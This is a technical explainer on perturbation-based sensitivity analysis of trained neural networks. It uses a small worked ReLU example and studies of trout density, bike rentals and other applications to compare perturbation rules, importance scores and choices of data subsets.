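# Perturbation-based sensitivity analysis of trained neural networks

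## Probing a trained network by changing its inputs

Perturbation-based sensitivity analysis is a way to find out which inputs drive a trained neural network's predictions. The analyst changes one or more input values in real data, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The average change over many cases estimates how much an input affects the output. Researchers have used the method on networks that predict trout numbers in mountain streams, plankton production in an estuary and the satisfaction of bus passengers.

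A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. The weights are then fixed, leaving a function f that turns a list of input variables (often called "features") into an output. This function returns an output for any list of numbers, including combinations that no one has observed. For example, a network trained to predict trout density will return a density for a stream two centimetres deep with the flow of a river in flood. Sensitivity analysis relies on this property to test changed inputs, but the property also causes many of the method's problems.

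### The basic loop

In its simplest form the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose some real samples from the data. These are the base samples.
2. Copy each one.
3. Change one input variable in the copy and leave the others alone. The recipe for the change ("add 1", or "take the value from another sample") is the perturbation rule, and the altered copy is a synthetic input.
4. Run the network on the synthetic input.
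5. Subtract the output for the base sample from the output for the synthetic input. The difference is the output change.
6. Average the output changes over all the base samples. The result is the sensitivity estimate for that variable.

If x is a base sample and x′ is its altered copy, the network f's output changes by f(x′) − f(x), and the sensitivity estimate is the mean of this change over n base samples. Computing the estimates for all p input variables takes n(p + 1) runs of the network, but requires no retraining or knowledge of the network's internals. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) groups these steps into the four stages of its title and shows that several popular explanation techniques follow them, despite their very different notation.

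In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article for programmers, Klimasauskas imagined a network that scores credit applications, where an application is refused if it scores below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.30. The score would rise to 0.60 with 10% more income, to 0.40 with 10% lower expenses, and to 0.31 if the applicant owned a home instead of renting. Low income is therefore the main reason for this refusal. Klimasauskas pointed out that home ownership might be the most important factor for another applicant.

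The credit result is local because it describes f around one point. An aggregated result, often called "global" in the literature, summarises many local ones. In the loop above, aggregation happens at step 6. Local and aggregated results can differ sharply, as a small example shows.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three input variables that computes

f(x1, x2, x3) = ½(|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|).

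Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is very common in modern networks. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), two units make an absolute value, and four make the whole function:

f = ½ReLU(x1 + x2) + ½ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ½ReLU(x1 − x2) − ½ReLU(x2 − x1).

The size of the formula's output is the smaller of |x1| and |x2|. The output is positive when x1 and x2 have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The effect of changing x1 therefore depends on x2, which statisticians call an interaction. The third variable, x3, has a weight of zero into every unit, so it does not affect the output.

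The table gives four samples, the output for each, and the output change when one variable at a time goes up by 1.

| Sample | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Change for x1 + 1 | Change for x2 + 1 | Change for x3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone had only samples A and B. Between them, x3 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the two are perfectly correlated. An analyst who can run the network can copy A, set x3 to 0.9, and see that the output is still 0, as it would be for any other value of x3. The output rose from A to B because x1 rose, and x3 happened to rise with it. Because changing an input tests the function rather than describing the dataset, it can separate two variables that move together in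 the data, which a correlation cannot do.

The x1 column shows that averaging can hide an input's effect. Raising x1 by 1 increases the output by 1 at A and B and decreases it by 1 at C and D. These changes average to zero, so x1 appears to have as little effect as x3 if we look only at the mean.

The zeros under x2 also need careful interpretation. This variable decides the sign of the output, but adding 1 to it changes nothing at any of the four samples. Subtracting 4 from x2 at B lowers the output from 1 to −1. Klimasauskas warned that an input that has no effect when changed slightly may still matter a great deal in combination with other values. The article's remedy was to enlarge the change until the output responds, which would never happen for x3.

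Trained networks are rarely as clean as this one. Klimasauskas also trained a small network on data in which two inputs determined the answer and a third was more or less random. The weights on the third input were small but not zero. Near the borders where the output switched between 0 and 1, the output was somewhat sensitive to all three inputs, because training had formed those borders from overlapping humps that did not quite fit. A small non-zero sensitivity estimate may reflect only this kind of imperfect fit.

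### How it differs from other ways of studying a network

One alternative is to calculate each input's importance from the weights alone, without using data, as Garson's 1991 method does. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* still used this method in 2026, citing as an advantage that it needs no additional training. In the single-hidden-layer version in *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites*, the analyst converts the absolute weights entering each hidden unit into shares that sum to one, adds up each input's shares across the units, and rescales the totals. For the example network, this gives 50% for x1, 50% for x2 and 0% for x3, which looks right.

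Suppose the network has two more units, both computing ReLU(x3), with output weights +½ and −½. They cancel exactly, so f and every output change in the table stay the same, but Garson's method now gives each variable a third of the importance. The connection weights method of Olden and Jackson, described with other methods in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (de Oña and Garrido, 2014), multiplies the signed weights along each path from input to output and adds the products. In the example network, the paths from x1 contribute ½, −½, −½ and ½, which sum to 0. The paths from x2 and x3 also sum to 0, so all three variables score 0. Neither method takes into account where the data lie, and different sets of weights can express the same function. This example does not settle which method does better in practice. On simulated data, *An accurate comparison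 of methods for quantifying variable importance* ranked connection weights first and Garson's method last.

Exact derivatives are much more closely related to perturbation. The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is the slope of the output as x1 changes by an infinitesimal amount, and software can compute it by working back through the layers with the chain rule. The *NeuralSens* package (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) does this for every sample and reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the slopes. In the example, the slope for x1 is +1 at A and B and −1 at C and D. The mean is again zero, but the standard deviation and root mean square are both 1, so they show the influence that cancels out in the mean.

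Slope and perturbation agree for a small enough change but can differ for larger ones. At A, the slope predicts that adding 3 to x1 will raise the output by 3, but the output rises by only 2 because the function bends where x1 overtakes x2. A yes-or-no variable such as "owns a home" can't change by an infinitesimal amount, so perturbation is the natural choice for it.

Networks that predict equally well can have different derivatives, although Pizarroso and colleagues also maintained that derivatives don't depend on how the network is trained, so long as it predicts precisely enough. In all four samples x3 equals 0.1 + 0.8·x1, so a second network could replace x1 by (x3 − 0.1)/0.8 throughout and match f perfectly on the data, yet its slope for x1 would be zero everywhere. Something similar seems to happen with real data. De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks, identical except for their random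 starting weights, on the answers of bus passengers in Granada. Under the derivative method, any of the 12 variables could score anywhere from 0% to 100% in relative importance, depending on the network. Two perturbation methods gave narrower ranges for some variables, but de Oña and Garrido still found the rankings too unpredictable. Whatever the method, a sensitivity estimate describes one trained network and may not hold for another that predicts equally well.

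A different line of work searches for the perturbation instead of fixing it in advance. Security researchers look for adversarial inputs, which are changed slightly in whatever way most damages a prediction. Counterfactual explanations, which *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) includes in its survey, identify the smallest change that yields a desired output. The credit example, about what would turn a refusal into an acceptance, comes close to this. If every variable can move from its value at A by at most 1 in either direction, a worst-case search finds an output change of size 1. Random shifts within the same limits, drawn evenly in both directions, produce output changes that average zero. A network can therefore look steady on average even when a few chosen inputs change its output a lot.

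Finally, one can delete a variable, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy falls. This tests whether the remaining variables are enough to predict the output, so the result reflects the data and the training procedure as much as f. If x1 were deleted from the four samples above, the substitute network built on x3 would fit them just as well, so accuracy would not fall, even though the original network's output changes whenever x1 does. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and as Pizarroso and colleagues note, the result can depend on the order in which variables are deleted and on the initial conditions of each training run.

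### Origins in ecology and simulation

Ecologists began using neural networks at the start of the 1990s, and Lek, Giraudel and Guegan list early applications from greenhouse modelling to trout management. The networks predicted well, but ecologists also wanted to know how elevation or water speed affected the predictions. Lek, Belaud and colleagues studied this in *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks* (1996), using what they called "fictitious configurations" of the inputs. Their data covered 232 stretches of 13 streams in the central French Pyrenees, with about 12,000 trout sampled by electrofishing. The network had eight inputs, eight hidden units and one output, trout density.

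The researchers first retrained the network without each variable in turn, and performance dropped every time. Then, using the full network, they moved one variable at a time through 12 evenly spaced values between its observed minimum and maximum. At each step they held the other seven variables all at their minimum values, then at their first quartiles, medians, third quartiles and maxima, and plotted the median of the five outputs as one point on a curve. Others soon called this the profile method. The curve for elevation peaked between 600 and 1,000 metres, fell steeply up to about 1,300 and then went flat, a more complicated shape than the steady decline that most field studies had reported. Predicted density rose with shelter until shelter covered about 2% of the area and changed little beyond that, in line with an earlier statistical analysis of Pyrenean trout.

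The profile method differs from the basic loop in using artificial starting points. For example, there may be no stretch of river where seven variables are all at their minimum at once. Lek and colleagues recognized this problem and left open whether to reject situations "not physically encountered". Meanwhile, they judged the curves by whether they agreed with field knowledge. This check is reasonable but weak, because a curve that contradicts field knowledge could be either an error or a discovery.

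A second ecological method stays closer to real data by adding random noise to one variable in the real samples and leaving the others unchanged. Later authors credit this method to Scardi and Harding (1999), who ran a sensitivity analysis on networks with three and twelve inputs, trained on measurements from Chesapeake Bay, in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*. Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues (2018) used the method for a freshwater fish in north-eastern Italy in *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*, adding noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to variables scaled from 0 to 1. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven such techniques in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*.

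People who build simulations already knew these ideas. Sensitivity analysis grew out of the design of laboratory and field experiments, and *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces its move to experiments on computer models. Engineers and hydrologists already separated local analysis, at one setting of the inputs, from global analysis, across their whole range. The Morris method, a standard tool from 1991, moves through the input space by changing one input at a time and collects the resulting differences in output at many points. Scholbeck and colleagues argued in 2023 that explaining machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the machine-learning community had reinvented parts of it without crediting the earlier work.

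Scholbeck and colleagues point out a limit to the similarity between simulations and trained networks. A simulation built from physical laws can reasonably take inputs from anywhere in the space its designers had in mind. A trained network is based only on its data, and when the input variables are correlated, large parts of the input space contain little or no data. The network's outputs there are extrapolations and may not reflect any process in the world. They still show what the network computes, which may be enough for debugging, but not for learning about trout. For that purpose, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing the differences only where the training data are dense.

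## Making synthetic inputs and scoring the change

In the basic loop, the analyst chooses how to change an input variable and how to turn the output changes into one number. Either choice can alter the result. In the three-variable example network, x2 seems to have no effect when the analyst adds 1 to it, but it has as large an effect as x1 when values are swapped between samples.

A base sample is a pair (v, u), where v is the value of the variable under study and u holds the values of all the others. A perturbation rule supplies a new value v′, and the synthetic input is (v′, u). Unrestricted rules set v′ without regard to u, while conditional replacement draws a v′ that is plausible given u, which requires a model of how the variables are related.

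### Rules for numerical variables

The simplest rule is a fixed shift, v′ = v + h, where h is the step size. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, applied it to a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but the procedure would be the same for a neural network because it uses only the model's predictions. Raising the temperature by 5 °C increased predicted rentals by 307 bikes a day on average. For one day at 8 °C, the increase was 2,699. The average excludes 48 of the 731 days because adding 5 °C would have put them above the highest temperature in the data.

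The step size h often comes from a practical question, such as how the prediction would change if the day were 5 °C warmer or the patient a kilogram heavier. When there is no such question, Löwe and colleagues suggest using one unit, or a measure of spread such as one standard deviation.

A percentage shift, v′ = (1 + d)v, avoids choosing a separate step size for each variable. Barbot and Gatti (2022), in *Unsupervised learning for structure detection in plastically deformed crystals*, used this method on a simulated nickel crystal under compression. For each atom, they counted how many of the angles between its neighbours fell into each of nine ranges. They used these nine counts to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They then raised one count at a time by 10% and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.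 Three counts had noticeably larger effects than the others, and the rest of the study used only those three.

The drawback of increasing each input by 10% is that large values change more than small ones and zeros don't change at all. An atom in undisturbed nickel has 12 neighbours, which form 66 angles. The three highest-scoring counts are 24, 12 and 24 for such an atom, leaving 6 angles for the other six counts combined. A 10% increase therefore adds 2.4, 1.2 and 2.4 to the top three, but only 0.6 in total to the other six. These larger steps may explain part of the top three's higher scores.

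Adding random noise, v′ = v + ε, changes the input by a new random amount each time instead of a fixed step. Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2014), in *The artificial neural network approach based on uniform design*, used noise to study the production of iturin A, an antifungal antibiotic. Their network predicted the yield from the amounts of three amino acids added to the broth. They varied each amino acid in turn, giving it 30 random values within one standard deviation of its mean while holding the other two at their means. The standard deviation of the predictions was 271.1 when asparagine varied, 114.4 for proline and 54.8 for glutamic acid. As in the profile method, the starting point was artificial, so the network's response to noise around the average recipe may not match its response around any recipe in the data.

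In a sweep, the analyst sets the variable to each value on a grid, v′ = g1, g2, …, gm, and records the output each time.

Plotting f(g, u) against g for a single base sample gives an individual conditional expectation curve. Averaging these curves over all base samples gives the partial dependence curve. Peng and colleagues also ran a five-point sweep across the whole range of each amino acid. Near the middle of the range, the results resembled those from the noise. Towards the edges, the slopes were 660.5 for asparagine, 428.5 for glutamic acid and 292.0 for proline, so glutamic acid and proline swapped second and third places.

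Sweeping x1 in the example network produces curves that rise for samples A and B and fall by the same amount for C and D. The partial dependence curve averages them, so it is flat at zero and hides the effect of x1 on each sample.

Clamping sets the variable to the same reference value in every sample, v′ = r, usually zero or the mean, to imitate the variable's absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove a variable, and several of them, including the image methods Occlusion and RISE, set it to zero. But a network processes zero like any other value, so setting a temperature to 0 °C produces a prediction for a cold day rather than for a missing temperature.

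Permutation takes v′ from another sample, usually by shuffling only one column of the data. Every new value therefore occurs in the real data, and the column keeps its distribution. Breiman introduced the technique along with random forests. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods on equations from Feynman's physics lectures, includes it and averages over K separate shuffles, since the result of a single shuffle depends on chance. With a small dataset, one can instead give each sample the value of every other sample in turn.

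The table shows the average absolute change in output for samples A to D of the example network under these rules.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 10% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Add noise, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap in every other sample's value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Only clamping and swapping detect x2, because only they move it far enough to change the output. Even a large change to a variable can leave the output the same. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of a model that computes v(1 − v). Replacing v with 1 − v never changes the output, although the output depends only on v.

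### Switching categories

Nobody can add 5 to "rain", so a categorical variable needs a rule of its own. Statisticians have often used a reference category. For every sample, they first set the variable to the reference category r, then switch it to another category c, and record f(c, u) − f(r, u). The sample's real category plays no part. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, propose starting from the real category instead:

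output change = f(c, u) − f(v, u).

This matches the fixed shift, which also starts from the sample's actual value. It also gives a sample already in category c an output change of zero.

Löwe and colleagues leave samples already in the target category out of the average, since the switch doesn't change them. In the bike data, switching the 710 days without rain to rain lowers predicted rentals by 803 on average. Including the 21 rainy days as zeros would reduce the average drop to 780. The difference is much larger for a common category. Switching the 268 days that were not clear to clear weather adds 386 predicted rentals on average, but averaging over all 731 days would give about 141.

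When samples are left out, switching in opposite directions no longer gives equal and opposite effects. Turning 21 holidays into ordinary days adds 196 predicted rentals on average, while turning 710 ordinary days into holidays removes 133. With a reference category, both averages would cover the same 731 days and differ only in sign. Löwe and colleagues' version measures the effect of a switch only on the days that could undergo it, which is more natural, but a reader comparing two of these averages has to remember that they describe different days.

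Neural networks usually take a categorical variable, such as weather, as several inputs, one per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. The analyst has to change these inputs together, because shuffling the "rain" input alone would produce some days marked as both clear and rainy and others with no weather marked.

### Turning output changes into a score

Let Δ be the output change for one base sample. The common scores are:

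- signed mean change: mean(Δ)
- mean absolute change: mean(|Δ|)
- mean squared change: mean(Δ²), or its square root
- change per unit: mean(Δ/h), for a fixed shift of size h
- increase in prediction error: mean error on the synthetic inputs minus mean error on the base samples

When x1 goes up by 1 in the example network, the rises and falls in the output cancel, so the signed mean and the change per unit are both 0. The mean absolute and mean squared changes are both 1. The increase in error depends on the correct answers, which the other four scores do not use.

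For a fixed shift, Scholbeck and colleagues call each Δ a forward marginal effect and the signed mean of the Δs the average marginal effect. The definition also covers shifting several variables at once. For example, making each day 5 °C warmer and 10 percentage points less humid gives an average marginal effect of 414 rentals.

The signed mean is the only one of the first three scores that gives a direction, and it is easy to explain to a client. For example, the model predicts 307 more bikes on average when it is 5 °C warmer. Its weakness is that positive and negative effects cancel, which also occurs outside toy examples. The individual effects that average to 307 had a standard deviation of 611. Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarizing a non-linear model with one such average, and prefer separate averages for subsets whose members respond similarly.

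The signed mean is nearly useless with permutation. Suppose the variable v acts independently of the other variables u, so that the network's output is g(v) + k(u). Shuffling v only rearranges the values of g(v) among the samples, so their total stays the same and the signed mean is exactly zero, however strongly the output depends on v.

Using absolute or squared changes prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling, but squaring gives large changes more weight. Swapping x1 between the example samples changes the output by 1 in two-thirds of cases, and swapping x2 changes it by 2 in one-third of cases. The mean absolute change is 0.67 for both, while the mean squared change is 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2. The squared score is better for an analyst who cares about rare, large effects, though a few odd samples can dominate it.

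Dividing the change in output by the step size gives a rate, such as rentals per degree, but rates from different step sizes are comparable only where the model is roughly linear. The bike model's average rates are similar for two step sizes, with 61 rentals per degree for a 5 °C step (307 rentals in total) and 58 in a separate run with a 1 °C step. In the example network, the rate varies more with step size. Adding 3 to x1 changes the four outputs by 2, 1, −2 and −1, an average absolute change of 0.5 per unit, which is half the rate for a step of 1.

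Many papers report only relative scores. Barbot and Gatti divided each count's increase in error by the total for all nine. Huang, Wang and Liou (2013), in *Discovering Weighted Patterns in Intron Sequences*, trained a network on short patterns in human introns, the stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein. They shifted each input up and down by the same percentage, summed the absolute output changes, and divided each sum by the smallest one. The least influential pattern in each of their two groups therefore scored 1.00, and the most influential scored 34.39. Dividing by the smallest score makes every result depend on the score that is probably noisiest, and it fails if a variable like x3 scores zero.

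Huang and colleagues tested whether their scores were useful by using them as weights in a separate classifier, which labels a sequence according to the most similar known sequences. The classifier's error rate was 25.21% with equal weights and 16.88% with the scores as weights. So the scores carried some information about introns as well as about the network, although equal weights are a weak baseline.

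### Output change or increase in error

Permutation importance usually means the increase in error, which can be measured in several ways, after shuffling a variable's values. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* uses the fall in R², the share of the variance in the correct answers that the model accounts for. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by that variance, so the fall in R² is the increase in mean squared error divided by a constant, and both measures rank the variables in the same order.

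The change in error can also be scored as a ratio. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" as the expected error after switching the variable's values between samples, divided by the original error. A value of 1 means no reliance. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) repeats the argument that ratios may be easier to compare across models, because they are relative to each model's own error. If the error rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in one model and from 1.0 to 1.2 in another, both differences are 0.2, but the ratios are 3 and 1.2. The ratio is undefined for a model whose original error is zero.

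Scores based on error can disagree with scores based on outputs, because a network may respond to a variable that does nothing for its accuracy. For squared error, a line of algebra shows how far apart they can be. Let y be the correct answer for a base sample and e = y − f(v, u) the network's original error. After the perturbation the error is e − Δ, so the squared error grows by

(e − Δ)² − e² = Δ² − 2eΔ.

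Averaged over the samples, the increase in error is the mean squared change minus twice the mean of eΔ. For a perfect predictor, e is always zero, so the two scores are equal. If the perturbation tends to push outputs towards the correct answers, eΔ is positive on average, so the increase in error is smaller than the mean squared change and can even be negative.

All of this can happen in the example network without changing the network. Clamping x1 to 0 changes the outputs of A to D by 0, −1, 0 and +1. We can then suppose three different sets of correct answers.

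| Correct answers for A, B, C, D | Mean squared output change | Error before | Error after | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, −1 (the network is right) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 (it overshoots) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (it should ignore x1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the network depends on x1 and x1 is informative, yet the increase in error is zero. This is because the network responds to x1 twice as strongly as it should, which produces the same error as ignoring x1. An analyst looking only at the error would conclude that the network doesn't use x1.

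Real data contain noise, so no network can be right every time. The two scores still agree on average for the ideal predictor, which outputs the mean of y for each combination of inputs. Its errors average zero at every combination, so they are uncorrelated with Δ, provided the rule doesn't use the correct answers to choose v′. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a related result, that under conditional replacement half the increase in squared error equals the mean squared difference between the ideal predictions with and without the variable.

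How much this helps in practice depends on how close a trained network comes to the ideal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about noise, the ideal predictor does not depend on a variable that adds no information beyond the others. A consistently trained model should therefore respond less to such variables as its training data grow, and their experiments with neural networks, random forests and other models support this. The guarantee is weaker with little data, because a network may memorise noise in a useless variable. Perturbing that variable will then clearly change the output, but the error on fresh data may barely change or may even fall.

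The choice between measuring the change in output and the increase in error should depend on the question. The output change suits someone checking whether a loan model's output depends on applicants' postcodes, whether or not postcodes make the model more accurate. Computing it doesn't require correct answers, so the analyst can also use it for new applicants whose loan outcomes aren't yet known. Someone deciding which measurements are worth paying for needs the increase in error, computed on data not used in training.

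### Differences or derivatives

Scholbeck and colleagues argue for reporting the forward difference instead of the derivative. The forward difference is the exact change in output for a stated step, whatever the shape of the model. A derivative has no step size, but people read it as the change in output from a one-unit increase in the input, which assumes that the model is linear over that unit. In their example, a curve between 0.5 and 1.5, the resulting error is almost as large as the true change.

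Their other objection, which matters less for neural networks, is that slopes are no use for models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and so have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

The forward difference has a gap too, since it gives only the two ends of the move. For this Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure. Imagine moving gradually from v to v + h, and draw a straight line between the outputs at the two ends. The measure is

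1 − (squared distance between the model and the line) / (squared distance between the model and its own mean),

with both distances added up along the way. A value of 1 means that the model is perfectly straight, and a value of 0 or less that its mean describes it at least as well as the line does. When x1 rises by 3 at sample A, the output climbs from 0 to 2 and then stays there, and the measure is 1 − (4/27)/(4/9) = 2/3. For the joint change in temperature and humidity, the bike model averaged only 0.36. The 414 extra rentals are a correct average for that particular change, but half the change need not bring half the rentals.

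Analysts had long combined derivatives across samples, for instance by their root mean square, without much justification. In *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) derive these combinations from perturbations. They move each base sample by its own small amount, then choose one measure for the total size of the moves and another for the total size of the output changes. The sensitivity is the largest possible ratio of output change to move size, in the limit as the moves shrink to zero.

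What comes out depends on the two measures of size. If each sample may move by up to the same small amount, and the analyst adds up the absolute output changes, the result is proportional to the mean absolute slope. Adding up squares and taking the root gives the root mean square slope. If instead the samples share one budget of movement, with squares for both measures, the worst case spends the whole budget on the sample with the steepest slope, and the result is the largest absolute slope in the data. Pizarroso and colleagues show that all these cases belong to one family,

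M(α) = (mean(|slope|^α))^(1/α),

which runs from the mean absolute slope at α = 1 to the largest at α = ∞. The signed mean isn't in the family.

Plotting M(α) against α shows whether a variable matters everywhere or only in some places. In the example network, the slope for x2 is zero at A, B, C and D. Suppose a fifth sample is added at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, where the slope for x2 is 1. M(α) for x2 is then 0.2 at α = 1, 0.45 at α = 2 and 1 at α = ∞. The slopes for x1 have size 1 at the four original samples and 0 at the new one, so its curve starts at 0.8 and rises only slightly to the same maximum. The average alone would make x2 look minor, even though it is the only variable with a nonzero slope at one of the five samples.

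The proof assumes a function without sharp bends. ReLU networks violate this assumption where they bend, but samples rarely land exactly on those points. The larger limitation is that the theory covers only infinitesimal changes to the input. It justifies using the root mean square to summarize how strongly a network's output responds near the data, but it does not justify multiplying that figure by 5 °C to estimate the effect of a change that large. For a specific finite change, Scholbeck and colleagues' argument holds, and the forward difference is the better choice.

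### Probabilities and log-odds

A two-class network usually computes an unbounded score z and then converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Either can serve as the output f, and statistical software often offers both. For example, the R documentation page *marginal_effects function* lists a "response" scale (the default) and a "link" scale, which for a logistic model are probabilities and log-odds, respectively.

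The sigmoid compresses changes in probability near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds z by 1 takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but takes 0.99 only to 0.996. For a single base sample, the choice of scale cannot change the ranking of variables that push the output in the same direction, because the probability always rises with z. It can change the ranking when the analyst averages over samples. For example, two patients might have predicted risks of 0.50 and 0.99. Changing variable A raises z by 1 for the first patient and has no effect on the second, while changing variable B raises z by 3 for the second patient and has no effect on the first. The mean change in probability is 0.116 for A and 0.005 for B, so A ranks higher on that scale. B ranks higher on the log-odds scale, with a mean change of 1.5 against 0.5 for A.

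Probabilities are the right scale when the result will inform a decision about risk, since a patient gains little from learning that 99% has become 99.9%. They also suit readers who want the answer in percentage points. Log-odds are better for studying what the network has learned, because they can show a variable's effect even when the network is already confident. However, they can make tiny changes in probability near 0% or 100% look large. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as a change of 2.3, more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

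With more than two classes, the analyst should track the difference between two classes' scores rather than one score alone. Adding the same constant to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score can change even when the probabilities don't. The constant cancels out in the difference between two scores, which is the log-odds of one class against the other.

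## Choosing the subset of data to perturb

In the example network, the mean change for adding 1 to x1 is +1 over samples A and B, where x2 = 2, −1 over C and D, where x2 = −2, and 0 over all four. All three figures are correct. They differ because a sensitivity estimate is always an average over some set S of base samples:

estimate(S) = mean of f(x′) − f(x) over the base samples x in S.

"The effect of x1" is incomplete until the analyst has named S, just as it is incomplete without a step size.

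Using all the data is also a choice of S. If a share q of the samples has x2 = 2 and the rest have x2 = −2, the mean change for x1 is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This mean is 0 in the example, where q = 0.5, but it would be 0.5 if q were 0.75. Two hospitals could run the same network and report different overall sensitivities only because they treat different patients.

Opposite effects also cancel in trained models. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated data with three inputs (a, b and c), each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Apart from noise, the correct answer was 3a − 6b when c was negative and 3a + 6b otherwise. They trained a random forest on 1,000 samples, and its partial dependence curve for b was almost flat, although b has a larger effect than a in every sample. They point out that averaging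 the rising and falling curves separately would be more meaningful.

An effect can also be diluted by averaging over many samples that barely show it. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) fitted a model to very similar data and examined c, which decides the direction of b's effect. In the fitted model, the interactions were concentrated where c lay between −0.025 and 0.025, a range that holds about one sample in 40. A small shift in c barely changes the model's output for the other samples, so even the mean absolute change over all the data would be small, but the changes would be large in a subset near c = 0.

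### Which samples to change, and where the new values come from

Some perturbation rules replace a sample's values with values from other samples. The analyst then chooses both the base samples and the samples that supply the replacement values. People often treat these choices as one decision.

Suppose we want to know how x2 affects the output for samples with x2 = 2, so the base samples are A and B. If the replacement values must also come from A and B, every new x2 is 2 and the output doesn't change. If they can come from any other sample, A's output stays at 0, but B's falls from 1 to −1 in two of its three swaps, so the mean absolute change is 0.67. A hospital would face the same choice if it wanted to know how age affects predictions for patients over 80. Replacing their ages with those of other patients over 80 shows whether the difference between, say, 82 and 95 affects the predictions,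 whereas using ages from the whole hospital mostly shows how the predictions change when the age is much lower.

*GRANITE* (2026), a framework for explaining models region by region, takes replacement values only from the region being explained, except for fixed reference values such as zero, which may lie outside it. Each replacement value can also come from a smaller set than the data being perturbed. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) describes a method that perturbs all the data but shuffles values only within subgroups, which makes impossible inputs less likely.

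A fixed shift doesn't use values from other samples, but it can move a sample out of its subset. For example, adding 5 °C to a 14 °C day makes it a 19 °C day. The result still counts towards the average for cool days, because the subset is defined by the samples' original values.

The set of base samples can also change unintentionally, because the bike-rental averages exclude days that a shift would push beyond the observed range. Making each day 5 °C warmer and 10 percentage points less humid excludes 49 of the 731 days. When Löwe and colleagues also lowered the wind speed by 5 miles per hour, the shift excluded a total of 117 days. The average gain rose from 414 rentals to 538, but not all of the extra 124 can be credited to the lower wind speed, since the second average covers 68 fewer days. A fair comparison would compute both averages over the same 614 days.

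### Ways to define a subset

The simplest subsets are defined by the value of one input variable, such as patients over 80 or days below 16 °C. An analyst can choose them before running the network and reuse them unchanged for new samples or another network. But the analyst has to know which variable to use. Grouping the four example samples by x1 puts A with C and B with D, and the effects of x1 still cancel within each pair. Only grouping by x2 separates the samples whose effects cancel.

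A subset can instead contain all the samples that truly belong to a given class, such as patients who have the disease. This subset is also the same for every network, and it includes the patients whom a network wrongly classifies as healthy. Selecting it requires the correct answers, so it can't be used for patients who don't yet have a diagnosis.

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) treated the class of an image as a variable in the analysis. They altered images in several ways at once and fed them to three image-recognition networks. They then divided the variance of the networks' internal activity among several variables, including the alterations, the image's class and the part of the dataset it came from, and among combinations of these variables. A large joint share for class and blurring, for example,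 would mean that the effect of blurring depends on the class, so an average over all classes would describe it poorly.

For debugging, the natural subset is the samples that the network gets wrong, which should come from data it was not trained on. In another of the simulations by Molnar and colleagues, a random forest had a much higher error on test data than on its training data, where the error was low, so its training errors would have been a poor guide to where it fails. The subset also depends on how "wrong" is defined. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for patient groups in which clinical risk models performed unusually well or badly. The groups it found depended on whether the search used calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates), the share of true cases caught, or the share of alarms that were right.

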